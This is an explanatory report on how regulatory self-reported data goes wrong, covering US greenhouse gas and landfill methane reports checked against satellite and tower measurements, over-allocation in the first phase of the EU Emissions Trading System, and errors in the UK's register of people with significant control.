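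Where no such block exists, officials have to find the nonfilers and build a case. GAO's *Toxic Chemicals* (1991) records that EPA issued guidance on how to target them after GAO's review, but that Congress never followed GAO's recommendation to give EPA explicit power to inspect facilities under the TRI law. Enforcement can be slow even when the owner is known. One Pennsylvania operator was responsible for about 210 wells, recorded on old hand-drawn maps that were often wrong. An inspector spent six to eight months looking for the wells, some of which were under brush or beaver ponds, and the department gave the case a lower priority because it could not find them all.

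Regulators can prioritize non-filers by size. In 2021, 388 Pennsylvania operators with 11 or more conventional wells sent no well-condition report. Together they had at least 4,268 wells, and the department could write to or visit all 388 for a small fraction of the cost of pursuing more than 4,000 owners.

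## How US facilities calculate greenhouse gas reports, and how far measurements differ

Companies that do file with the GHGRP can still report the wrong amount. Researchers have used aircraft, satellites and towers to measure some of the reported emissions. Their measurements closely match the reports for carbon dioxide from power stations, but hardly match them at all for methane from landfills.

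### From the fuel bill to the report

The operator of a factory with a gas boiler first has to choose a method for calculating the boiler's carbon dioxide emissions. The program permits four methods, called tiers, which EPA (2024) summarizes and eCFR's *General Stationary Fuel Combustion Sources* sets out in full. Capacities in the table are in Btu of fuel per hour, and 250 million Btu per hour is about 73 megawatts.

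| Tier | What the operator measures or records | What comes from a standard table | Who typically uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel burned | Heat content, emission factor | Units up to 250 million Btu; gas units of any size with suitable bills |
| 2 | Fuel burned, heat content | Emission factor | Units up to 250 million Btu; larger ones burning gas or light oil |
| 3 | Fuel burned, carbon content | Nothing | Larger units burning other fuels |
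| 4 | Carbon dioxide and gas flow in the stack, continuously | Nothing | Large coal or waste burners that already need stack monitors |

Under Tier 1, if the factory's bills show that it bought 600,000 million Btu of natural gas, it multiplies that amount by the standard factor of 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu and reports about 31,800 tonnes. Under Tier 3, a facility that burns coal multiplies the weight of the coal by its carbon content and then by 44/12, because 12 tonnes of carbon produce 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned.

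Operators may always use a higher tier than required, and they may use different tiers for different fuels. They generally can't use Tier 1 if they already test their fuel's heat content regularly. Their choice may also depend on the monitoring equipment they have, according to EPA's *GHGRP Methodology and Verification*. A lower tier isn't necessarily less accurate, since pipeline gas varies so little that standard factors often give very accurate results. Household waste varies so much that EPA generally considers stack monitors the best method for it.

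The operator then enters the figures in EPA's online system, which checks them during entry. A missing figure can block the report, but an operator can usually submit despite a warning about an unusual value. Someone at the company must certify that the report is true, accurate and complete. EPA decided against requiring outside verifiers, so it runs a larger set of checks itself after submission. EPA's *Report Verification* describes thousands of checks in all. Some test whether quarterly figures add up to the annual total, or whether a site's reported operating hours exceed the 8,784 in a leap year. Others compare each report with the previous year's, with those of similar sites and with outside data such as filings to the Department of Energy. EPA staff review the flagged entries and contact the operator, who must explain the figure or correct it and resubmit. Operators have to keep the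 supporting records for at least three years.

### What the automatic checks can catch

If the factory's clerk types 6,000,000 instead of 600,000, the reported emissions are ten times the previous year's, and the checks should flag the error. But if the gas meter reads 5% low every year, the report understates emissions by about 1,600 tonnes a year and looks normal. Comparing it with the gas supplier's records might not help, because the supplier may bill from the same meter.

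Comparing a facility's report with those of similar sites does not catch an error if all the sites use the same faulty emission factor. If one operator measured its emissions and reported four times as much as its competitors, the checks would flag the more accurate report and pass the others.

The US system for tracking hazardous waste contains errors of a kind that automatic checks catch well. Each shipment needs a form called a manifest, and more than 99.5% of manifests are still on paper, so waste handlers type them into data files. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's e-Manifest System* (2026) found that in the records for 2022 to 2024, about 40% of the 356,000 identification numbers for waste producers were invalid, as were about half of the 1,300 numbers for treatment, storage and disposal sites. About 800 manifests listed more than 1,000 tons, which is more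 than any shipping container can hold, and four of them listed nearly a million tons.

The invalid numbers mattered less than their frequency suggests. Waste Dive reported that those for waste producers covered only 1% of the tonnage, because many belonged to very small producers. A wrong unit distorts a total far more. In one case, someone entered tons instead of pounds and overstated the shipment 2,000-fold. The four largest entries alone would add almost four million tons. The system now warns users when a volume exceeds the container's capacity, which should stop many of these errors. A similar limit would not catch a landfill that reports only a quarter of its methane, because that figure would be plausible.

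### Two ways to calculate a landfill's methane

Buried food, paper and other organic waste give off methane as they rot. Many landfills pump out some of the gas and burn it or send it elsewhere for use, and microbes in the soil cover consume part of the rest. In simplified form, the calculation in eCFR's *Calculating GHG emissions* is:

methane emitted = (generated − collected) × (1 − share consumed in the soil) + collected gas that escapes burning

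Landfill operators meter the gas they collect but have to estimate how much the waste generates. The decay method starts from the tonnage buried each year and applies standard values for the waste's carbon content and rate of decay. The gas-capture method divides the collected methane by an assumed collection efficiency. Until 2025, the program's table listed this efficiency as 60% under a thin daily cover of soil, 75% under an intermediate cover and 95% under a final cover. Operators averaged these values, weighted by area, and counted areas without gas collection as zero.

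Suppose a landfill collects 7,000 tonnes of methane a year and assumes that its wells capture 70% of the methane the waste generates. It calculates that the waste generated 10,000 tonnes and that 3,000 escaped collection. If the wells actually capture 38%, the waste generated about 18,400 tonnes and 11,400 escaped, nearly four times as much. Both estimates of escaped methane ignore the methane that soil breaks down and the collected methane that doesn't burn. As with a mass balance, a moderate error in the assumed efficiency causes a large error in the calculated emissions.

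The gas-capture method can also get the direction of change wrong. If cracked pipes halve the gas collected at a landfill that generates 10,000 tonnes, the amount escaping rises from 3,000 to 6,500 tonnes. But if the calculation still assumes that 70% of the gas is collected, the calculated amount falls from 3,000 to 1,500 tonnes. The rules tell operators to exclude hours of shutdown or poor operation when they calculate how long the system ran, which corrects only for failures they notice.

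### What the measurements found

*Quantifying methane emissions from United States landfills* (Cusworth et al., 2024) describes an early large aerial survey, which covered more than 200 US landfills between 2016 and 2022. The survey found concentrated sources of methane at 52% of them. According to Carbon Mapper, a methane-monitoring nonprofit, the measured rates averaged 1.4 times what the landfills had reported to the GHGRP.

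*Global satellite survey reveals uncertainty in landfill methane emissions* (Dogniaux, Maasakkers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,447 satellite observations of 151 waste sites on six continents. The satellites belong to GHGSat, which employs several of the researchers, but the satellites performed well in blind tests in which outside scientists released known amounts of gas. For sites that reported to a national program, the correlation between measured and reported emissions was 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none. Of 37 landfills, 14 emitted at least twice what they reported. Others emitted less than they reported, and the survey found no significant overall bias.

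With 37 sites, a measured correlation of 0.03 is statistically consistent with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.35, so the result doesn't prove that the reports contain no information. A single site can also reverse a correlation. For the EU landfills, it fell from 0.76 to −0.62 when Dogniaux and colleagues left out one site.

Three studies of US landfills used methods better suited to estimating annual totals. *Quantifying urban and landfill methane emissions in the United States* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) examined 53 landfills by combining readings from TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument that maps methane every day, with a model of how winds carry the gas. *Satellite monitoring of annual US landfill methane emissions and trends* (Balasus, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) averaged the same instrument's data over each year from 2019 to 2023 for four isolated landfills in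 the Southeast. *Seasonal Landfill Methane Emissions Driven by Temperature and Pressure* (Hallward-Driemeier, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a tower to measure methane near two adjoining landfills in New Jersey for two and a half years.

The table divides measured emissions by the result of each calculation, so a figure above 1 means that the calculation was too low.

| Study | Gas-capture method | Decay method |
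|---|---|---|
| Dogniaux and colleagues, US sites | About 2 | About 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, 53 landfills | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Balasus and colleagues, 4 landfills | About 6 | About 1.5 |
| Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues, 1 complex | About 5 | About 2.7 |

All four studies found that the gas-capture method underestimated emissions. Wang and colleagues traced the error mainly to the assumed collection efficiency. Outside Los Angeles, the landfills assumed an average of 70%, but the satellite data implied 38%. An earlier analysis of TROPOMI data, described in Burrows (2024), *EPA underestimates methane emissions from landfills and urban areas, researchers find*, put the typical figure closer to 50%. EPA lowered the assumed efficiencies by 10 percentage points from 2025, which is too small a correction by either estimate. Moving from 70% to 60% raises calculated emissions by a little over half,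 while Wang and colleagues' results imply almost a fourfold increase.

A larger uniform correction would introduce new errors. Nine landfills around Los Angeles collected an estimated 85% of their gas, more than the 78% they had assumed, so they overreported their methane emissions. Elsewhere, collection efficiencies ranged from 5% to 90%. Wang and Tatsutani (2026), in *Quantifying Urban and Landfill Methane Emissions in the United States*, conclude that no simple change to the formulas is likely to fix the reports.

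### Testing the benchmarks

Dogniaux and colleagues found that the decay method overstated emissions by half, while the other studies found that it understated them. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the instruments detect. GHGSat detects concentrated plumes of about 100 kilograms an hour or more, and Dogniaux and colleagues counted an observation with no visible plume as zero. TROPOMI measures all the methane above an area, including gas that seeps thinly through the soil. At the Sampson County landfill in North Carolina, Balasus and colleagues used TROPOMI to estimate average emissions of 30,000 tonnes a year, while nine GHGSat observations in an earlier study averaged the equivalent of 7,000 tonnes a year.

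The detection limit also determines which reports satellites can test. A steady leak of 100 kilograms an hour comes to 876 tonnes of methane a year. If a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that is about 24,500 tonnes, just under the GHGRP's reporting threshold. GHGSat could therefore miss a landfill only slightly above the threshold much of the time, especially if its methane escapes over a wide area.

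Site selection biases the results in the opposite direction, because landfills that emit far more than they report are more likely to be included than landfills that emit less. The GHGSat survey included only sites where satellites had detected at least one plume, and Wang and colleagues could estimate emissions for only 53 of the 381 landfills in their study areas. The fourfold error is therefore a poor guide to reporting errors at small landfills that no satellite can measure.

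Most satellite and aircraft results also cover only brief moments. The GHGSat survey had a median of five observations per site, all in daylight and clear weather. In New Jersey, emissions peaked in winter and rose when air pressure fell. Columbia Climate School's *Long-Term Study Suggests Landfill Methane Emissions Are Far Higher Than Estimates* (2026) explains that surveys may miss the worst periods because falling pressure often brings clouds and aircraft usually fly in summer. Dogniaux and colleagues found no significant link between emissions and weather, but their emission rates had a median error of about 45%, which could hide a link.

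The tower avoids the snapshot problem, but it covers only one site, and the researchers are wary of assuming that the fivefold gap holds at other sites. Other nearby methane sources can't explain the gap, which was more than 2,000 kilograms an hour. A composting plant and a sewage works together emitted at most 350 kilograms an hour.

Computer models are a weaker benchmark. Climate TRACE, a nonprofit coalition, publishes modeled emissions for thousands of waste sites, but its figures had a correlation of only 0.18 with Dogniaux and colleagues' measurements. Some of its inputs may be out of date. *Global Identification of Solid Waste Methane Super Emitters Using Hyperspectral Satellites* reports that, for the Norte III landfill in Buenos Aires, Climate TRACE relied on 2013 data that gave 3.3 tonnes of methane an hour. The study itself measured 22 tonnes an hour, the same as the GHGSat average.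 For eight landfills, the study's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with earlier measurements, though they tended to be about 30% higher. Measurements of the largest sources therefore agree with one another much better than with reports or models.

### When the reporter chooses the method

Landfills that collect gas must calculate their emissions with both the gas-capture method and the decay method, then report the result they believe represents them better. In 2022, 840 of the 1,123 reporting landfills collected gas. According to Balasus and colleagues, 570 chose gas capture and 219 chose decay, while 49 had to use gas capture because they had collected more methane than the total calculated with the decay method. The other two reported figures that matched neither method.

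The choice of method has a large effect on the national total. If every landfill with a choice had used the decay method, US landfills would have reported 6.7 million tonnes of methane for 2022, almost twice as much as if they had all used the gas-capture method. The official figure was 4.3 million tonnes, 19% lower than in 2005. Balasus and colleagues attribute the fall to more landfills choosing the gas-capture method. If landfills had used the decay method throughout, the 2022 total would have been the same as in 2005. *Investigation of U.S. landfill GHG reporting program methane emission models* (2024) reviewed data for 1,325 landfills and also found that emissions rose under one method and fell under the other.

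Free choice would bias the total even if both methods were right on average. Suppose each has an independent, bell-shaped error of typical size s, and every operator reports the lower result. The average error is then:

−s ÷ √π ≈ −0.56 × s

If s is 50%, the total comes out 28% too low, and the automatic checks would pass every report.

The New Jersey landfills show that it is hard to infer a facility's motive from its choice of method. For 2023, the closed Edgeboro landfill calculated 26 kilograms of methane an hour by the gas-capture method and 577 by the decay method. It had switched to gas capture in 2019 and reported the lower figure. The active Middlesex County landfill next to it calculated 510 by gas capture and 403 by decay, and reported the higher figure. Middlesex has always used gas capture, even in 2010, when the result was about ten times the decay figure. Edgeboro's switch is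 consistent with choosing the lower result, but Middlesex's record isn't. The choice of method also doesn't explain the whole gap between reported and measured emissions. Even if both landfills had reported their higher result, the total would have been 1,087 kilograms an hour, compared with a measured rate of about 2,700.

The program limits the damage by requiring landfills to submit the figures behind both methods. Without those figures, researchers could not have recalculated the national total. If a registry collected only the result each facility chose, a change of method would look like a real fall in emissions.

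### Oil and gas: rare leaks and standard factors

Oil and gas operators have traditionally calculated much of their methane by counting equipment and multiplying by standard factors. This works poorly when a few sites cause a large share of the emissions. Suppose 990 of 1,000 sites each leak 1 kilogram an hour and the other ten each leak 100. Those ten account for about half the total. If engineers measure 50 sites at random to derive a factor, there is a 60% chance that they include none of the ten. Their factor will then be about half the true average, and companies that use it correctly will still underreport their combined emissions.

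Real emissions are about this uneven. In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, Sherwin and colleagues (2024) analyzed aerial surveys of six regions that produced about half of the country's onshore oil. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of well-site emissions. They estimated that about 3% of the gas produced in these regions escaped, roughly three times the rate in the national inventory. Shen and colleagues (2022) found a smaller gap in *Satellite quantification of oil and natural gas methane emissions in the US and Canada*, estimating US emissions at about 80% above the inventory. Both papers compared their results with the inventory, which also covers companies too small to report to the GHGRP, so a reporting threshold can't explain the difference.

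Aircraft fly low enough to find smaller leaks than satellites can. *The Efficacy of Methane Leak Detection and Repair (LDAR) Programs in Practice* describes a survey of 508 sites in British Columbia that used a laser instrument that can detect sources of a few kilograms an hour. But an aircraft that passes a site once or twice may miss a leak that comes and goes, so surveys are better at estimating a region's total than one company's yearly emissions.

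In 2024, EPA revised Subpart W, the part of the GHGRP that covers oil and gas. Operators now have to report releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour that their usual calculations leave out. If they can't establish when a release began, they may have to assume it lasted up to 91 days, which at the minimum rate is about 218 tonnes. The revision also changed how sites calculate unburned methane in engine exhaust. The general fuel rules used a factor of 1 gram per million Btu of gas, but oil and gas sites now have to use separate factors for engines and turbines. For a common type of compressor engine, the new standard factor is roughly 500 times the old one. A station where such engines burn 100 million Btu an hour all year would report more than 400 tonnes of this methane, up from less than 1 tonne.

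These changes should raise reported emissions even if actual emissions stay the same. The increase will vary, because operators can also use more of their own measurements, which may be lower than the standard factors. The new methods generally apply to emissions from 2025 onward, so a rise in that year's reports would be weak evidence that companies were leaking more. If EPA ends most reporting, as it has proposed, there will be few later years to compare.

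The rule on large releases would also do little to improve the accuracy of reports from the oil fields near Bakersfield that Finnegan and colleagues studied. Their estimate works out to about half a kilogram of methane an hour per well, and even one of the highest-emitting wells was far below the rule's limit of 100 kilograms an hour. Finding a few very large leaks would not correct the emission factor used for thousands of small vents.

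### Carbon dioxide from power stations and oil sands

Carbon dioxide from burning fuel is much easier to calculate than methane. Nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide, and power stations keep good records of their fuel because it is their main expense. Large coal-fired stations also have continuous stack monitors. If an operator underestimates the carbon in its coal by 3%, it reports about 3% too little carbon dioxide. A similar error in a landfill's gas collection efficiency can change its calculated methane emissions by 10% or more.

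Satellite measurements support the reports. *Quantifying CO2 Emissions From Individual Power Plants From Space* (Nassar et al., 2017) estimated emissions from a few US coal-fired power stations on particular days, and its estimates differed from the reported daily figures by 1–17%. The sample is small, and the satellite is less precise than a good stack monitor, so the comparison can rule out a twofold error but not a 5% error. Fuel records provide a better test of small errors.

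Canada's oil sands are an exception. In 2013, researchers flew around surface mines in Alberta and measured the carbon dioxide leaving them. *Measured Canadian oil sands CO2 emissions are higher than estimates made using internationally recommended methods* (Liggio et al., 2019) found that emissions per barrel were 13% to 123% higher than estimates based on the companies' published data. If the measured rates held for a full year's production, the mines' greenhouse gas emissions would be 64% higher than reported.

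The flights covered only a few weeks in late summer, so the annual figure is based on the assumption that emissions per barrel were similar during the rest of the year. An error in that assumption could explain some of the smaller gaps but is unlikely to explain one of 123%. These sites also burn fuels they make themselves, such as petroleum coke and process gas, so there may be no supplier's bill to show how much they burned, as there would be for a power station that buys all its coal. The companies had used recommended methods, so checking whether they had followed the rules would not have found the difference.

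## Baseline data and over-allocation in the first phase of the EU Emissions Trading System

Operators in the EU ETS can save money by underreporting their emissions. Before the first phase (2005 to 2007), however, they could gain by overreporting their past emissions, because these helped determine how many free allowances they would receive.

### What a high baseline was worth

Governments cap total emissions by limiting the number of allowances, which companies can trade. A company that can cut emissions for €5 a tonne will do so and sell its spare allowances to one that would have to spend €30. EU law required governments to give away at least 95% of the first-phase allowances. Nearly all governments divided these among installations according to each one's baseline, which was its average emissions in recent years.

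Suppose a plant emitted 100,000 tonnes a year but reported 105,000 to its government. If it received allowances for its full reported baseline for three years, it would get 15,000 extra allowances, worth about €150,000 at the price of about €10 that analysts expected before trading began. If the plant then underreported its 2005 emissions by 5%, an analyst comparing the two figures would see a fall from 105,000 to 95,000 tonnes, although the plant's actual emissions had not changed.

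### How governments drew up the first plans

Each of the 25 member states wrote a national allocation plan, which set a total number of allowances and usually divided it among industries and then among installations. Each plan needed the European Commission's approval. The law creating the system dates from October 2003, and the plans were due by the end of March 2004. According to *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008), only five arrived on time, and the Commission approved the last one, from Greece, almost six months after trading had begun.

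Governments had reasonably good national inventories of carbon dioxide emissions, but these were based on statistics for total energy use and had no figures for individual installations. Most governments had no legal power to demand such figures, so they relied on what companies volunteered. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006) found in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances* that where a country had earlier data for its installations, companies' new submissions could differ from it by up to 20%. Germany wanted to use 1990 as the base year, but nobody could recover reliable figures for that year.

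Officials had little time to verify the submissions, but they compared them with other information where they had it. Companies also had a reason to watch one another, since a competitor's inflated claim could reduce their own share of the allowances. But this incentive does not prevent inflation across all companies. If every company inflates its baseline by 5%, the shares stay the same, and a government that derives its national total from those baselines issues 5% too many allowances.

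Some governments' rules raised baselines even when companies reported their emissions accurately. Britain averaged emissions over six years and let companies leave out the lowest year. If a plant's emissions vary randomly around a steady level, typically by 10%, dropping the lowest of six years raises the average by about 2.5%. Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic let installations use their most recent emissions instead of the average if the recent figure was higher. Hungary negotiated a baseline with each large emitter.

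Growth forecasts added further error. Governments wanted to give industry roughly what it would need in 2005–2007, so they had to predict output, fuel prices and efficiency for groups of installations that nobody had modeled before. Industries argued that their prospects differed, and Britain increased its number of sectors from 14 to 52. Istvan Bart, whom Buchner and colleagues quote, pointed out that a reasonable forecast for a sector is always lower than the sum of what its companies would consider safe. If each of 100 plants asks for enough to cover a 10% rise, their requests add up to a 10% rise, even though some plants will grow and others will shrink.

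The Commission made governments remove 290 million allowances from their plans for the three years. Ellerman and Joskow estimate that the final caps were still only 1–2% below expected emissions. Weather and economic growth can change emissions by 5–10%. If forecasts are unbiased but have a typical error of 5%, a cap set 1.5% below the forecast will exceed actual emissions 38% of the time, even if no company reduces its emissions. A surplus was therefore quite likely even with honestly reported baselines.

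### The price fall of April 2006

The price of an EU emissions allowance fell 54% in four days, from €29.20 at the close on Monday, 24 April 2006 to €13.35 by Friday, as countries reported their 2005 emissions. On Tuesday the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their installations had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allowances covered. France and the Walloon region of Belgium also reported surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders expected.

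The Commission published the figures for individual installations on 15 May. These were the first reports that outside verifiers had checked. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) put 2005 emissions at 2,007 million tonnes and allocations at 2,088 million, a surplus of 3.9%. Records for Poland were incomplete, and Ellerman and Buchner calculated that filling the gap differently would raise the EU surplus to 4.6%. *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Kettner, Köppl and colleagues, 2007) also arrived at 4.6%, using data available in January 2007. *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007) put the surplus for 2005 and 2006 together at about 3%, or 60 million allowances a year.

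Traders had known the size of the cap since mid-2005, so it was the level of emissions that surprised them. The high price before April 2006 had been a poor measure of scarcity. Power companies that were short of allowances had been buying, while many companies with a surplus were small or in Eastern Europe, where some of the registries needed to deliver allowances were not yet open. By spring 2007 the price was below €1, because companies couldn't carry first-phase allowances over into 2008. Second-phase allowances lost about a third of their value in April 2006 and then stayed near €20.

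### Surpluses by country and industry

Ellerman and Buchner's national figures for 2005 range from a large shortage of allowances in Britain to a surplus of half the allocation in Lithuania.

| Country | Allocated (million tonnes) | Emitted (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage, % of allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +12.8 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4.4 |
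| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6.3 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +12.7 |
| Denmark | 37.3 | 26.5 | +29.0 |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1 |

Graichen and Graichen's averages for 2005 and 2006 show surpluses of 19% in pulp and paper, 18% in both iron and steel and ceramics, 6% in oil refining, and 5% in cement and lime. Combustion installations, mostly power and heating plants, were short by 0.4%. Much of this pattern was deliberate. Many western governments gave factories the allowances they were expected to need and assigned any shortage to power companies, which faced no competition from outside the EU and could often cut emissions by burning gas instead of coal.

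Part of the steel surplus was an accounting effect. Some steelworks passed waste gas from their blast furnaces to a power station, which burned it and reported the emissions, but the steelworks received the allowances. When Graichen and Graichen corrected for this in Belgium, the steel industry's surplus fell from 37% to 5%, and a 15% shortage at combustion installations became a 3% surplus.

Small installations had the largest gaps between allocation and emissions relative to their size. Kettner and colleagues divided installations into three groups by emissions. Among the smallest, which together produced 5% of emissions, the gap had a standard deviation of 461% of the average installation's allocation. Among the largest, which produced half of emissions, it was 29%. In 2005, 6,800 installations had spare allowances and 2,903 fell short. Inflated baselines would produce that imbalance,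 but so would governments that preferred to allocate slightly too much.

### Over-allocation or real cuts

A company has spare allowances if its government gave it too many, but also if it cut its emissions. Ellerman and Buchner reserved the term over-allocation for allowances beyond what companies would have emitted without the scheme. To judge where it had probably happened, they calculated a ratio for each country:

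net ratio = country's net surplus ÷ sum of the surpluses at installations that had one

For a country with a net shortage, the ratio uses the shortages instead and is negative. A ratio near +1 means that hardly any installations were short. Lithuania's ratio was almost exactly +1, since only three of its installations were short, and Britain's was −0.72. When allocations are about right, shortages and surpluses appear side by side, because some installations produce more than expected and others less, and those that can cut emissions cheaply sell allowances to those that can't. Countries with ratios above +0.6 had received 29% of all allowances and had a combined surplus of about 100 million. Ellerman and Buchner took this surplus as the possible extent of over-allocation if none of it came from emission cuts or unusual conditions.

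The ratio can be misleading. Denmark also scored close to +1, but it was the only country without a serious data problem, because it had already run its own carbon trading scheme. Its 2005 surplus was 29%, but would have been about 15% if it had issued a third of its three-year allocation that year instead of 40%. Much of the remaining surplus probably arose because rain filled Scandinavian reservoirs and let hydroelectric plants replace coal. In 2006, which was dry, Danish combustion installations emitted more than their allowances covered.

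The British shortage is equally weak evidence that the baselines were accurate. British installations emitted more than their allocation in 2005 but less than their combined baseline. The shortage therefore arose because the government had set the allocation well below the baseline.

To estimate how much companies had cut, Ellerman and Buchner projected the baselines forward to 2005 and subtracted verified emissions. Allowing for inflated baselines, the calculation is:

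cut = reported baseline × (1 − inflation) × (1 + growth) − verified emissions

Inflation here is the share of the reported baseline that companies never emitted. The baselines totalled 2,078 million tonnes and represented emissions around 2002. If there was no inflation and emissions would have grown 3.5% by 2005 without the scheme, companies would have emitted about 2,150 million tonnes that year, so they cut 144 million. Each percentage point of inflation reduces that cut by about 21 million tonnes, and inflation of a little under 7% eliminates it. Ellerman and Buchner did the calculation by region and found that baselines would have to be about 5% too high in Western Europe and 12% too high in Eastern Europe for there to have been no cut. They thought errors that large were unlikely, but knew of no study that had measured them, and concluded that the cut was probably between 50 and 200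 million tonnes. According to Ellerman and Joskow, *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) narrowed this to 50–100 million tonnes in each year after the 2006 data appeared.

Ellerman and Joskow cite an estimate that doesn't depend on the baselines. Delarue and colleagues ran a simulation with actual fuel prices and electricity demand, and estimated that power companies cut emissions by 88 million tonnes in 2005. If that is right and factories cut nothing, the baselines were between 2% and 5% too high, depending on which growth rate in Ellerman and Buchner's range applies. If factories also made cuts, the baselines were more accurate than that. Inflation of a few percent is therefore plausible, and the British rule about dropping the lowest year shows that some of it could have arisen even if every reported figure was true.

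In *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, Anderson and Di Maria (2011) used a statistical model of past industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the scheme. Over the three years of the pilot phase, they found over-allocation of about 280 million allowances and emissions cuts of 247 million tonnes. They also found 73 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", or emissions above the model's estimate. They suggest that uncertainty about future rules may have caused this inflation, since a company that expected its next allocation to depend on current emissions had a reason not to cut them. If the next phase lasted five years and based yearly allocations on average emissions over three years, one extra tonne emitted in those three years would use up one allowance at the time and bring a third of an allowance in each of the five years, or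 1.67 in all.

These results depend heavily on the model. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, an earlier version of the study by Di Maria, Anderson and Convery, found over-allocation of 376 million allowances, emissions cuts of only 107 million tonnes and emissions inflation of 119 million tonnes. Those figures imply that the scheme slightly increased emissions, while the 2011 figures imply a net reduction of 174 million tonnes. Both versions found substantial over-allocation, so that conclusion is safer, but neither shows how much came from inflated baselines rather than from forecasts or deliberate generosity.

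### Verified data, one cap and benchmarks

For the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, the Commission could compare each government's proposal with verified emissions for 2005. It cut the proposed caps by 10.5% on average, and those of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania by about half. The approved total was about 6% below 2005 emissions from the same installations. Nine Eastern European governments challenged the cuts in court, and some argued that the Commission's method ignored how fast their economies were changing.

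Some industries continued to receive too many allowances even after the data improved. Sartor, Lecourt and Palliere note in *Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3* that over-allocation was still substantial in key sectors in 2008, before the recession reduced output. A single EU-wide cap replaced the national totals in 2013, so governments can no longer help their own industries by forecasting high emissions.

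The EU also stopped basing free allowances on each installation's own past emissions. In the third phase, it multiplied an installation's past output by a benchmark, a standard amount of emissions per unit of product, and adjusted the result for some later changes in capacity and activity (Branger 2014). Suppose two plants each made a million tonnes of the same product, and one emitted 800,000 tonnes and the other 950,000. Under the old method, the dirtier plant would receive 150,000 more allowances. With a benchmark of 0.77, both would receive 770,000, and neither would gain by overstating its past emissions. Either could still gain by overstating its output, but officials can check output against sales records.

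Governments had considered benchmarks for the first phase but mostly gave up on them. The Netherlands developed 120 before dropping the idea, because plants that seem alike often make different products. Producing finished steel rolls takes more energy than producing slabs, so a single benchmark per tonne of steel would have favored slab makers. Benchmarks also required data on output, which companies were less willing to share than data on emissions.

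### When the use of a figure is still open

The baselines were vulnerable to misreporting because companies supplied them while governments were still deciding how to use them. A company in that position will guess how its data will be used and err in whichever direction would help it. A government that asked companies how many AI chips they held before it had settled its policy would face the same problem. Companies would gain from overcounting if they expected quotas based on past holdings, and from undercounting if they expected fees or inspections. The errors might run in both directions, in which case no single correction would fix the total.

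If a government announces how it will use the data before collecting them, companies no longer have to guess, but they still have an incentive to misreport. Officials can, however, predict the direction of the errors and check the figures that companies would gain most from misreporting. It is safer to use records that companies made earlier for another purpose, preferably one for which the same error would have cost them money. Most EU governments had no such records in 2004, but Denmark did because companies in its earlier trading scheme had already had to account for their emissions.

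## Errors in the UK ownership register and the checks added since 2024

Officials who set Europe's first emissions caps could at least compare companies' claims with national energy statistics. Companies House had no similar data for checking ownership, and until March 2024 it had little power to question what companies filed. The Companies Act required it to accept filings in good faith, so a false but complete form could go onto the public register.

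### Absurd entries and plausible ones

Some early errors were obvious. The form had free text boxes, and the law firm Thrings noted 2,160 owners listed as born in 2016, others listed as born in 9988, and more than 500 spellings of "British". Most of the 2016 birth dates probably came from people who typed the current year by mistake, but a few may have been correct. Global Witness found several companies at one London address whose apparent controllers were children under two.

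Companies House later added menus and age prompts to the form for new companies, as Global Witness noted in a 2018 analysis of the whole register. Like the automatic checks on emissions reports, these changes catch impossible entries but not plausible false ones.

### What the government measured in 2019

By December 2018, 99.27% of the companies and partnerships covered by the law had complied, according to the UK business department's *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (BEIS, 2019). But a company counted as compliant if it filed any answer, true or false. About 12% said they had no person with significant control or were still trying to identify one.

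The review also used a survey of 500 companies, 92% of which said they had at least one PSC. A company can legitimately have no PSC, so this figure isn't a compliance rate either.

A more useful test compared the number of PSCs each company gave in the survey with the number on the register. The two numbers matched for 67% of the companies that answered. Where they differed, the median gap was one person. Some respondents may have miscounted, and some companies may have changed owners between the filing and the survey. But the test would miss a company that registered the wrong person, because the number would still match. The true share of wrong entries could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

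Companies House had run a narrower check in early 2018. A company may name a parent company instead of a person, but generally only if the parent keeps its own PSC register or has shares on certain stock exchanges. Companies House wrote to more than 3,000 companies whose named parent might not qualify. Over 70% changed their records, 5% confirmed that the entry was correct, and Companies House was still pursuing the rest. The error rate doesn't apply to the whole register because Companies House chose companies it already suspected. All of these companies had counted as compliant because they had filed.

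The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinizes the government's evidence on regulation, said the first draft of the post-implementation review did not properly assess whether the register had met its objectives (*Post Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register*, 2019). The final version of the review concluded there was no evidence either way on whether the register deterred crime.

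### Owners of a hundred companies

In 2019, Global Witness found 6,711 companies whose registered owner controlled more than 100 companies, and suggested that these owners could be nominees. Another 8,872 companies named a foreign parent that was unlikely to qualify, and 487 belonged to loops in which companies appeared to own themselves.

Someone who controls a hundred or more companies isn't necessarily a nominee. In its 2018 analysis, Global Witness found 31 such people, who together controlled more than 9,000 companies. One of them ran a business that creates companies and sells them ready-made. He controlled 997, most of them dormant, and may well have been their real owner until a customer bought them. Because each person controlled about 300 companies on average, changes by a handful of people could also explain the fall from more than 9,000 to 6,711 within a year.

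The count could also be too low. The register had no unique identifier for each person, so someone who gave different addresses for different companies could look like several people.

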